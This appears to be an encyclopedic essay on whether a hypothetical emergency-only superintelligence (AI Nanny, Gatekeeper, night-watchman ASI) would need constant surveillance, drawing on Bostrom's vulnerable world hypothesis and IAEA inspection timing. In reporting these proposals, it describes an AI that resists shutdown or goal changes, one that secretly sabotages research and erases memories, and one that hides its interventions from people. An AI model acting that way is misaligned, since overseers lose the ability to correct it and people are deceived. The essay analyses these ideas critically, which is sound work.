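# Whether an AI that intervenes only in catastrophes must watch everyone all the time

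## Proposals for an AI that acts only in emergencies

An emergency-only AI is a hypothetical system with overwhelming power, designed to act only to prevent catastrophes and otherwise leave people to govern themselves. Writers on the long-term future of technology have proposed versions of it since at least 2011, under names such as AI Nanny, Gatekeeper and night watchman. They worry that technology is putting mass destruction within reach of small groups, or pushing great powers towards war, faster than existing governments can respond. An AI that could stop anyone might remove these dangers, and if its mandate were narrow enough, ordinary life and politics could go on much as before.

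An AI that acts only in emergencies has to notice a developing catastrophe before it can stop it. That seems to require constant observation, even when it leads to no report or action. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described this kind of surveillance for what he calls a "vulnerable world", in which some technology makes civilization easy to destroy. Most people who have proposed an emergency-only AI discuss the need for such observation in only a few sentences.

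These proposals are usually modelled on the night-watchman state, which the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a 2025 internet forum post, describes it as the smallest government that can keep the peace. Such a state protects people against violence, theft and other violations of their rights, and it keeps a monopoly on force, for instance by dismantling militias that could stop it from protecting people. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds enforcing contracts and defending against foreign attack. It gives a social safety net as an example of what the state would not provide. The AI versions keep the monopoly on force and expand it, because the most likely challenger to a very powerful AI is another one.

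### What the AI may prevent and what it must leave alone

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an "AI Nanny" about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with control of a large force of robots and connections to factories, buildings and self-driving cars. Its main purpose is to delay the "Singularity", a point Goertzel expects at which AI becomes vastly more intelligent than people and the future becomes very hard to predict, so that there is time to work out how to make it go well. The Nanny would block technologies that threatened its goals and would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he admits is somewhat arbitrary. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), a journal article on the same idea, also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity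 permanently.

The Nanny is more a precursor of the emergency-only AI than an example of one. Goertzel also gives it a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of food, water and housing, which would require it to act every day. He puts no area of life off limits to it, but he does give it a strong inhibition against actions that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance.

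He also assumes that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could bring about a good Singularity. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed, arguing that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of "Friendly AI", an AI that reliably keeps goals that are good for people. If they are right, limiting the machine's purpose does little to make it easier to trust.

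In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) described a dozen possible futures with advanced AI, two of which involve an AI similar to the Nanny. One of these AIs, the Gatekeeper, is a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. It would start by spreading ideas in favour of human self-determination. If researchers persisted, it would discourage or distract them, and as a last resort it would sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing memories of their progress. It would not intervene for any other reason, even to stop people from causing great suffering or going extinct.

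The other is the "protector god", which Tegmark compares to Goertzel's Nanny except that it hides. This AI maximises human happiness, but only through interventions that preserve people's feeling of being in control of their own destiny, and it hides well enough that many people doubt it exists. It might avert an accidental nuclear war and have everyone put it down to luck. It might also slip ideas for useful inventions to people in their sleep, so it would not act only in emergencies. To stay hidden it would have to let some preventable suffering happen, including some disasters, as the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park let some German submarine attacks go ahead to keep their knowledge secret. This differs from the restraint of a night watchman, which would leave small troubles alone because they are other people's business.

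That second kind of restraint is central to *A night-watchman ASI*. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI with far more than human abilities. The author assumes that researchers have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and that the world is still dangerous. If many people have powerful AI, some of them may turn to bioterrorism. If only a few governments have it, one that is falling behind may start a nuclear war before its rival's lead becomes decisive. To prevent such disasters, the author proposes that the leading powers build a watchman together, possibly under a treaty between the United States and China. After writing the post, the author learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been considering a very similar plan, with nearly the same name, in 2022.

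The watchman would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and would leave one-off murders and other small crimes to nation-states. In one hypothetical example, Russia prepares to invade Poland. The watchman would first announce that it could see the preparations and that the attack would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

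The post's list of duties goes well beyond catastrophes of this sort. The watchman would stop other developers from training rival superintelligences, or audit those systems to ensure they were harmless. It would resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals except through a procedure agreed beforehand. It would also block premature claims to regions of space, AI-enforced authoritarianism, and "underhanded negotiation tactics" such as extortion between governments. One commenter objected that these extras had little to do with a night watchman and that major powers would never accept them. They would also require the AI to observe more, since a threat made in private talks, unlike an army on the move, is not visible from outside.

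Forethought's essay applies the idea to a future in which people send out probes to settle the galaxy and beyond. No central government could police the probes, because news of an attack on another galaxy might take millions of years to arrive. Every probe would therefore have to carry its own nightwatchman, an ASI that keeps a decisive advantage over everyone else in the colony. It would enforce a short universal code: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create suffering on an astronomical scale. The second rule would cover false vacuum decay, for example, a speculative physical process in which a bubble expanding at the speed of light would destroy every particle it reached. The nightwatchman would also stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of itself. It could also be set up to enforce contracts and collect taxes, but the inhabitants would otherwise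 govern themselves however they liked.

### What the authors say about observation

Goertzel would connect the Nanny to "powerful worldwide surveillance systems, online and in the physical world", but he leaves open how much it would need to see. One of his reasons for wanting a Nanny is that he expects humans to become less and less able to monitor technology around the globe. Asked how the Nanny would catch someone building a machine smarter than itself, he compares it to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. The only objection to surveillance that he answers directly is that the equipment would be too hard to build. He replies that it is advancing quickly for more ordinary reasons, and he cites David Brin's book *The Transparent Society* for the prediction that everyone will soon be able to see what everyone else is doing. He agrees with the complaint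 that the whole scheme is odious, but says that government is odious too and that he would welcome a realistic alternative.

Tegmark's protector god can make small, unnoticeable corrections because it is "closely monitoring all human activities". In his example, a protector god in the 1930s arranges for Hitler to die of a stroke once it understands his intentions. An AI that disguises its interventions as chance has to know more than one that acts openly, because it must act early, while a small push is still enough, and at that stage there may be little to observe except what people say, write and plan.

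Tegmark's Gatekeeper would use the least intrusive surveillance technology that could reveal an attempt to build a rival superintelligence. That rule sets no upper limit on surveillance, which might have to be extensive if someone could build a superintelligence on a few computers in a spare room. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), which summarizes each of Tegmark's futures in one line for the Future of Life Institute, lists another scenario with a similar effect, called "1984", in which a human-run surveillance state permanently blocks progress towards superintelligence by banning certain kinds of AI research. The Gatekeeper would be an AI and is supposed to keep its surveillance to the minimum that works, but it would have to find the same forbidden research.

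*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* covers surveillance in three sentences, under the heading "Minimally intrusive surveillance". The watchman must observe the world in enough detail to keep the peace. The author writes that this is easy for a threat as large as an invasion and a little trickier for bioterrorism, but guesses that even bioterrorism is "ultimately not that hard". The post offers no method to support this guess. An invasion needs tanks, fuel and thousands of soldiers in places where satellites can see them, whereas an attack with a virus might need only one laboratory that looks like many others.

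In forum comments on the post, some readers expected much more observation than its author did. One wrote that the watchman would have to surveil enough to prevent surprise attacks and attempts to overthrow it, and that a global monopoly on violence comes alarmingly close to global authoritarianism. Another, who likes the basic idea and had independently come up with a similar "Guardian AI", discussed a version in which a council of AIs and human overseers keeps the peace. This reader thought the founding powers would be tempted to evade the council and race for supremacy, so the council would need to monitor them constantly, along with everyone else.

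The fullest treatment is Forethought's essay, which concedes that surveillance "would probably have to be fairly extensive", because the nightwatchman must detect attempts to create superweapons, send spacecraft to other stars, or disable its monitoring. It might need to monitor every large industrial facility in a star system. That would still be far less than watching every person, though how much less depends on how small a workshop could produce something that endangers everyone else, which nobody knows yet. If it takes a large factory, the nightwatchman can watch factories instead of people. The essay also allows for different levels of scrutiny. Tax checks could be loose, because a few people escaping their taxes would do little harm, but surveillance against vacuum decay would have to be extremely robust.

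Unlike the earlier writers, Forethought requires proof that the AI will enforce a precisely written mandate and nothing more. It says that no present government should be trusted with such a system, because equipment for catching terrorists can also be used to find political dissidents. Forethought expects that builders will eventually be able to provide this proof, but it would probably oppose the plan if such strong guarantees turn out to be impossible.

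### Power, action and observation

In these proposals, "minimal" can describe the AI's power to override anyone, its occasional use of that power, or its observation, which continues even when no intervention is needed. The authors promise restraint mainly in how the AI uses its power. The promise doesn't cover the observation or the power itself, which is enormous by design in all of these machines, though a reader can easily assume it does. Of the four authors, Forethought comes closest to keeping the three separate, because it combines extensive surveillance with narrow enforcement.

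The Polish example shows that a watchman may need to observe widely even if it never uses force. If the plan works as intended, Russia backs down after the warning and the watchman makes no forcible interventions. But the watchman could give the warning only because it had already seen the preparations, and it could not have known beforehand that Russia was the country to watch. *A night-watchman ASI* also suggests dividing the watchman into separate systems that check one another: one decides what to do, another verifies that the decision falls within the mandate, and another carries it out. The post assigns no system to limit what the others may observe.

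A smoke alarm connected to a sprinkler has the same parts. The power is the pressurized water in the pipe, and the act is the spray, which may never happen. The observation is the alarm's sampling of the air, which continues day and night because an alarm that sampled only during fires would need another device to detect the fire first.

The smoke alarm is also a simple detector, meaning a device or procedure that takes in observations and sorts them into threats and non-threats. It measures the smoke in the air and sounds when the reading passes a fixed threshold. Burnt toast can cause a false alarm, which is when the detector flags a harmless event, or in other settings a harmless person, as a threat. A fire that smoulders behind a closed door without sending enough smoke to the alarm is a missed threat. For an emergency-only AI, someone must also decide what counts as a catastrophe, which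 is harder than deciding what counts as a fire.

A homeowner can trade missed fires against false alarms by adjusting the smoke alarm's sensitivity. A more sensitive alarm detects a smouldering fire sooner but goes off more often when someone makes toast. Reducing both errors at once requires better information, such as readings from a heat sensor in every room or footage from a camera above the stove. The camera could tell toast from a fire quite reliably, but it would also record everyone who came into the kitchen.

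## The argument that timely rescue requires constant watching

A camera above the stove is a sensible precaution because many house fires start in the kitchen. Nobody can name the corresponding room for a catastrophe that a handful of people might cause with a new technology. The case for constant watching grows out of this difference. In outline:

1. Some catastrophes are irreversible, so a rescuer must stop them beforehand.
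2. No threat of punishment deters some of the people who might cause them, so the rescuer must intercept those people.
3. The rescuer cannot intercept anyone without noticing a sign of preparation.
4. Anyone could begin to prepare, anywhere and at any time.

Therefore the rescuer must observe everyone all the time.

The argument does not quite establish that timely rescue requires constant watching. Anyone can try to forge banknotes, yet governments protect the currency largely by controlling special paper and inks, without watching every citizen. The argument must also assume that the warning sign of a catastrophe appears only in people's own conduct, so that monitoring shops, factories or laboratories would miss it, and that even a few misses would be too many. Whether those assumptions hold depends on the technology, and most of the disagreement about the argument is over them.

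### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known version is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it could not put one back. He hypothesizes that the urn contains at least one. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition".

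That condition is roughly the present state of the world. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution reliably solves problems that need worldwide cooperation, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so harmed them greatly. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

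Bostrom's main illustration, "easy nukes", changes one fact of physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have kept this secret, because he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and others would have made the same discovery anyway. A government could close the physics departments, but the expelled students would still guess at the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but shards and hidden stocks would remain. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, Bostrom expects that after the first few cities were destroyed, there would be police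 raids on homes, paid informants, continuous digital monitoring and on-the-spot executions for possessing the wrong materials.

Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario is his model for a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if it is more destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen in that year that kills billions after a single release, civilization would probably last only a few more years.

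In his other types, the danger comes from ordinary motives or from accident. A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors, usually states, a strong incentive to cause devastation, for instance because whichever nuclear power strikes first will survive. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each do slight harm for their own benefit, and the combined harm is devastating. His example is "worse global warming", a world whose climate is so sensitive that temperatures would rise by 15 or 20 degrees. A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger that leads to a disaster nobody wanted, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. The argument for watching everyone applies mainly to Type-1 vulnerabilities. A Russian invasion of Poland, the case in the night-watchman post, is closer to Type-2a, and in that case the watchman can watch armies instead of everyone.

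Bostrom finds it plausible that the residual includes more than one person in a million, which in a world of eight billion means over 8,000 people. He reasons that human character is so varied that a small fraction of people will do almost anything, out of ideological hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity. The figure is a guess, but his conclusion could hold even if it is much too high. If devastation required the loss of 400 cities and each perpetrator destroyed one, a rate of one person in 20 million would be enough.

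### Why he finds milder measures insufficient

Bostrom considers several ways to deal with a black ball and finds most of them useful in some cases, but none works in general. Stopping technological development would mean ending invention almost everywhere, which he would consider a catastrophe in itself. Slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones is worth attempting, but it fails where protection remains much harder than destruction. Censorship cannot prevent someone else from making the same discovery. Controls on materials work when the materials are scarce, but not when they are as common as glass. Punishment, even if it were certain, would not deter people who are willing to destroy civilization at great cost to themselves. Risk assessment lowers the risk only if it leads to some other measure.

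That leaves what he calls preventive policing. States would monitor their citizens closely enough to catch anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction, and some form of global governance would make sure every state did so. If one person with a pathogen could kill billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger all the others. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

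### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom illustrates very intensive surveillance with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with multidirectional cameras and microphones. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software infers what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer may ask the wearer to explain or to give a better view, or may send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

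People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover the space, as they do in most rooms and vehicles. The software blurs intimate parts of the body and can withhold faces and names until investigators need them. Both machines and people monitor the officers. Encryption would not keep messages private, because the cameras would see what people type and what appears on their screens. Bostrom deliberately chose the Orwellian names to remind readers that a government could use the system for other purposes.

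He writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the whole world could be continuously monitored for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. This is true if average output per person exceeds $14,000. In 2019 it was a little over $11,000 at market exchange rates, which puts the cost at about 1.2 per cent. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, output per person was roughly $17,000, which puts the cost at about 0.8 per cent. Market rates are the better guide to the cost of cameras and chips, which countries buy on world markets, while purchasing power parity is better for the wages of local officers. He has the order of magnitude right on either measure. The $140 is the weaker part of the claim, because it is hypothetical and he does not derive it from any costing.

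Bostrom adds that at this price the system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. An emergency-only AI would give up this saving, because it would not stop ordinary crimes such as burglary even when it saw them. The catastrophes it averted would therefore have to justify the full expense of the surveillance and the loss of privacy.

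### How much he claims

Bostrom's paper offers a "pro tanto" reason for surveillance, meaning one that counts in its favour but that other reasons may outweigh. He considers this reason's strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he does not say whether surveillance would be desirable overall. The press has sometimes made the argument sound like a recommendation. Futurism's *Big Brother*, a report on his talk at a TED conference in Vancouver, said he thinks mass government surveillance will be necessary to stop a human invention from destroying the world.

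The stronger reading has some basis in the text. In a summary for policymakers, Bostrom writes that civilization would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with Type-1 black balls. He means a capacity to protect against any such technology, including one that nobody has thought of. Against a particular danger that people can already foresee, narrower measures might be enough, such as background checks in certain laboratories, tracking of key equipment, or a rule that only a few closely monitored companies may synthesise DNA. He suggests that anyone who wanted to make the world safer in practice might start with measures like these, but warns that their protection would be partial and perhaps temporary.

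Slow, cumulative harms do not require the Panopticon either. In the "worse global warming" scenario, emissions take years to reach a dangerous level, so governments can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it matters little if a few escape. He makes an exception for harms that grow too fast for governments to respond afterwards, such as a mob that kills anyone who refuses to join it. For Type-2a vulnerabilities, he thinks more domestic surveillance could be harmful, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states with tight control over their own populations.

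In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen treats the Panopticon as an extreme measure, best considered if the hypothesis is very likely to be true and a catastrophic technology is about to arrive. Even then he is unsure it would be worthwhile, and he suspects there are alternatives, though he does not describe them. Bostrom thinks that waiting until the danger is apparent could be fatal. The system would take many years to build, but there might be only hours or days to respond if a blogger turned last week's laboratory result into instructions that anyone could follow. He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and keeping most of it on standby.

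### How many people would want to do it

One objection is that hardly anyone wants to destroy civilization. Bostrom's list of people who might use easy nukes includes extortionists and the merely curious, and a government could negotiate with an extortionist. People who want mass death for its own sake are presumably rarer, and they may also be less competent and find it harder to recruit help. But they do exist. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, sought nuclear and biological weapons, as did al-Qaeda. A Type-1 technology, by definition, also requires little competence for the damage it does.

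Bostrom argues that even a large reduction in the residual would achieve little. Nobody knows how destructive a future black ball will be, so nobody knows how many perpetrators it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from one to 10,000, and that the residual now contains 10,000 people. Halving the residual would prevent devastation only if the required number were between 5,000 and 10,000. That range covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of the scale's four orders of magnitude, so the probability is 0.3/4, or about 7.5 per cent. Bostrom himself estimates that halving the residual would reduce Type-1 risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

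He does not apply this arithmetic to surveillance, but on the same assumptions, a system that intercepted nine perpetrators out of ten would leave 1,000 at large and reduce the risk by only a quarter. Intercepting 99 per cent would halve it. To bring the risk close to zero, the system would have to stop almost every perpetrator, so anyone who accepts the arithmetic has little reason to settle for a moderately good system. This gives some support to the assumption that even a few misses would be too many, though it depends on the guess that the number of perpetrators needed to cause a catastrophe is as likely to be one as several thousand.

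In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating the residual as a fixed list of people. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them. The effect is named after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance gradually turned into totalitarianism, it would produce more people like her and make the world more vulnerable. Ćirković would therefore put effort into deradicalisation, which he thinks could at least buy time.

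The novel illustrates the mechanism but cannot show how common it is, and Ćirković does not estimate the size of the effect. The arithmetic above suggests how large it would have to be to cancel the benefit of surveillance. A system that caught half of all perpetrators would lose its entire benefit if it doubled their number, while one that caught 99.9 per cent would keep some benefit unless it multiplied them a thousandfold. The feedback he describes is therefore a serious objection to mediocre surveillance but a weak one if surveillance almost never fails.

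Surveillance could also lead to devastation more directly. Bostrom imagines rulers who would kill much of their own population to stay in power, but who now hold back because doing so would provoke revolts and ruin the economy. A centralised AI police force and robot workers could remove both restraints. If building the Panopticon increased this danger by as much as it reduced the danger from black balls, even someone who cared nothing for privacy would have no reason to build it. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic, and that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. He does not quantify either danger, so he cannot show which is larger.

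### Defence instead of interception

Vaccines, masks and air filters protect people whether or not anyone knows who the attacker is. If such defences were good and cheap enough, a society could withstand any attack without watching potential attackers. Nielsen, who calls simple and cheap instructions for catastrophe "recipes for ruin", points out that a recipe's power depends on its surroundings as well as on the laws of nature. Whether a virus causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems cope with it, and fire is less dangerous in a town with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade.

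Bostrom can accept all of this, since on his account a vulnerability ends once people have affordable protection against it. The dispute arises partly from his definitions. A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology that makes devastation extremely likely under present conditions, so by his definition a pathogen that vaccines would have stopped in time was never a black ball. Once someone grants that a black ball of this type exists and that its ingredients are everywhere, preventive policing follows almost automatically. The success of defence therefore affects how likely the hypothesis is to be true, but not whether surveillance follows from it.

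A vaccine invented in the same year as a pathogen might still come too late, because an attacker has to use the pathogen only once, in one place, whereas the vaccine must reach a large share of the population. Bostrom thinks there may never be an adequate defence against nuclear explosions. For pandemics, however, defence does weaken the first premise. An outbreak takes weeks or months to spread around the world, so a rescuer who missed the preparations might still contain it after the release.

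The opposite view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that people are extremely unlikely ever to discover capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is now. He implicitly believed this for most of his life but now doubts it. One argument for it is that if a catastrophe were easy to cause, it would already have happened by accident. People have used this reasoning to dismiss Ice-9, a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. Nielsen replies that accidents have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules, whereas someone who understood water well could search for the dangerous ones.

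Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium sand. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. Once they had learned enough chemistry, any of them could start a magnesium fire, which would feed on oxygen from the carbon dioxide and might consume everything in its path. Nielsen has made only a few rough checks of the chemistry. The example shows why the inhabitants of a vulnerable world might feel safe, but it isn't evidence that the Earth has a similar weakness.

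### Keeping dangerous technology out of reach

Restriction has worked reasonably well for nuclear weapons. Only nine states have them, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group ever has. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity, so energy is not what makes a bomb expensive. He also recalls that the weapons designer Ted Taylor believed a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to make for anyone who already had the plutonium. The protection comes from the difficulty of producing plutonium and the controls on it. Inspectors who guard such a material can ignore almost everyone without access to it.

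The claim that anyone could begin preparing anywhere is false for technologies with such a bottleneck. It may also be false at first for technologies that later become easy to use. Bostrom notes that a biological black ball might initially require special equipment and expert knowledge, perhaps for several years, and that screening staff in the relevant laboratories could meaningfully reduce the risk during that period. The case for watching everyone would begin only when the technology had spread to ordinary people, and the years before that could be used to find another remedy.

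Ćirković would start even earlier, by having researchers map the space of possible technologies, much like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that they could find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He answers Bostrom's pessimism about giving up technologies with the example of a car mechanic, who does not know every part in detail but does know which groups of parts tend to fail. He admits that researchers are far from a comprehensive map, but puts the burden of proof on those who think one is impossible.

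The comparison with the mechanic is less encouraging than he intends, because mechanics learned which parts fail from cars that had already broken down. An incomplete map could help people avoid known dangers, but not the ones it left out. Publishing the map would also be dangerous. Nielsen compares such knowledge to folk tales in which saying a demon's true name summons it, and Bostrom likewise warns that risk assessment can spread hazardous information.

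### Whether there would be anything to see

Even a rescuer who watches everyone can act in time only if preparations for a catastrophe look different from ordinary life. According to Bostrom, whether interception is feasible depends on how long the technology takes to deploy, how observable the steps are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from behaviour nobody wants to forbid. He believes that a state making full use of 2019 technology could stabilise a considerable part of the range of Type-1 vulnerabilities, but he does not work through a case to show it.

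This requirement is in tension with the claim that anyone could begin anywhere. The more common the ingredients and the simpler the steps, the harder they are to control at the source and to spot on camera. Buying a battery and a pane of glass, unlike buying plutonium, would not attract attention. In the easy nukes scenario, the materials might be recognisable as a weapon only in the last few minutes. Constant watching therefore helps most with technologies that are too widespread to control at the source but distinctive enough to recognise in time. For the very easiest technologies, both watching and restriction might fail.

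### A superintelligence in place of the state

Bostrom's observer is a state, or all states together, with software that flags suspicious behaviour and officers who decide how to respond. A superintelligent observer would avoid some of his difficulties, because it could do without human officers and would not need every government to agree. Bostrom says that, for his hypothesis, a single superpower able to impose order in an emergency would in theory be enough. An emergency-only AI would be an extreme case of such a power. But it would also be a single point of failure, a weakness Bostrom sees in world government, because no independent country would remain where people could try something else.

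A superintelligence could probably also infer more from less evidence. Where a human officer might need video of someone's hands, it might need only an odd combination of purchases, deliveries and electricity use. It might then leave most rooms without cameras, which would weaken the assumption that the sign shows only in people's own conduct. People would gain less privacy than the smaller number of cameras suggests, because the same skill would let it infer illnesses, affairs and political opinions from records that look harmless to a human.

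The AI might also be able to wait longer before acting. Police need time to cross a city, so they must respond to early and ambiguous signs, whereas a machine with robots nearby could wait until a weapon's final assembly, when its purpose is plain. How much this would help depends on the lead time, which is the time between the first observable sign of a catastrophe and the last moment at which anyone can stop it. But if robots were close enough to intervene anywhere, they would also be close enough to watch every place.

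Some alternatives to watching would look better too. A superintelligence might draw the map that Ćirković wants and keep it secret, so it would know which signs to look for without teaching anyone how to produce them. Everyone would then rely on it never to leak or use that dangerous knowledge. It might design vaccines and filters so quickly that it seldom needed to intercept anyone, although getting them to eight billion people would be hard to reconcile with the promise to leave people alone. And if its builders could prove that its mandate was fixed, as Forethought requires, it would not face the pressure that a government would to use the cameras for ordinary crime.

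The list of dangers would also grow to include rival superintelligences. An observer that looked only for pathogens and bombs would miss someone training a rival in a rented data centre. Nielsen expects superintelligent systems to discover and create kinds of phenomena that nobody has yet suspected, which would make a complete list of threats even harder to write.

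## How often and how widely such an AI must look

Bostrom thinks three factors decide whether anyone can intercept a plot, and the same factors determine how much an emergency-only AI would have to watch. Deployment time limits how long the AI can go without looking. How observable the plot's steps are determines where it has to look, and so how many people and places it must cover. If dangerous steps closely resemble harmless ones, it also has to look in more detail.

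"Constant watching" can mean frequent, broad or detailed observation, and a system can have one of these without the others. A speed camera works day and night, but it covers one stretch of road and records little besides number plates. A census covers everyone, but in most countries only once every ten years. A tax audit examines one person's papers line by line, but most people are never audited. Bostrom's freedom tag combines all three, filming everyone all the time and closely enough to follow their hands. Even if the AI must look often, it does not follow that it must look at everyone or look closely.

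### The timing condition

Suppose the AI checks a workshop at regular intervals. In the worst case, the first sign of a plot appears just after a check, and the AI does not see it until the next one. It then needs time to recognise the sign as a threat, and more time to respond. All of this must fit within the lead time:

gap between looks + time to recognise + time to respond ≤ lead time

If a plot has a lead time of 10 days, and the AI needs 1 day to recognise it and 2 days to respond, the AI can leave up to 7 days between looks. If the lead time is 6 hours, and the AI needs 1 hour to recognise the plot and 2 hours to respond, it must look at least every 3 hours.

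Neither schedule requires constant watching. If the AI checked a person for one minute every three hours, that person would be unobserved for more than 99 per cent of the day. The system would still be enormous, because covering eight billion people at that rate would take 64 billion checks a day.

Timing alone requires constant watching only when the lead time is barely longer than the AI's reaction time. If the AI takes three hours to react, it must look every ten minutes to stop a plot with a lead time of three hours and ten minutes. If the lead time is two hours, even constant watching fails, and the AI must react faster or catch an earlier sign. Reacting faster also lets it look less often. In the six-hour case, an AI that reacted in 30 minutes instead of three hours could wait five and a half hours between looks.

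The condition assumes that a sign lasts until the next look. A half-built bomb on a workbench might last that long, but a conversation or a delivery is over in minutes. The AI could compensate by reviewing records, such as a week of video at a time. But then a camera has to run continuously, so the long gap between looks no longer leaves anyone unobserved.

The condition also assumes that the AI never overlooks a sign. Suppose each look has a 90 per cent chance of catching the sign, and that one miss does not make another more likely. Three looks would then leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the plot. The AI would have to look every 56 hours to fit three looks into the seven days available in the ten-day case.

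### Random checks

Many inspectorates save effort by checking at random. Suppose inspectors visit one of ten laboratories each day, drawing lots to decide which, and a plot in one of them remains visible and stoppable for 20 days. Each visit has a probability q = 0.1 of finding the plot. The probability that n visits all miss it is (1 − q)^n, so the probability of catching it is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.1 and n = 20, this comes to about 88 per cent. Inspectors who visited the laboratories in rotation would see all ten in ten days, but plotters who knew the schedule could clear the bench on the morning of their inspection. Random visits are harder to prepare for, but they sometimes leave a laboratory unchecked for weeks.

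A detection rate of 88 per cent would deter most tax fraud, so inspectors would rarely have to catch anyone. But it would not deter the apocalyptic residual, and about 12 per cent of their plots would get through, which is too many if one miss is fatal. With ten independent plots, the chance that at least one got through would be about 73 per cent. Catching 99 per cent of plots would take 44 visits, and each further tenfold reduction in misses would take about 22 more. More visits would not help inspectors find a plot in an eleventh laboratory that was not on their list.

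### How nuclear inspectors set their timetable

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long used similar reasoning to time its inspections. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* gives an estimated "conversion time" for each kind of material, which is the time a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates cautiously assume that the state has already built the necessary plant, tested the process and made all the non-nuclear parts. Conversion time is therefore roughly the lead time if the first observable sign is missing material.

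The agency has also used "timeliness goals", which specify how soon it should detect that a state has diverted enough material for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, compared these goals with the conversion times:

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
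| The same materials in unused fuel or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals date from the 1970s. In *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, the retired IAEA official James Larrimore recalls that the agency kept them for 40 years with one exception, for spent fuel. The agency now sets the frequency of inspections for each state separately, based on factors including the state's nuclear industry and how well it cooperates. For states without an individual plan, it relies mainly on its older, uniform criteria.

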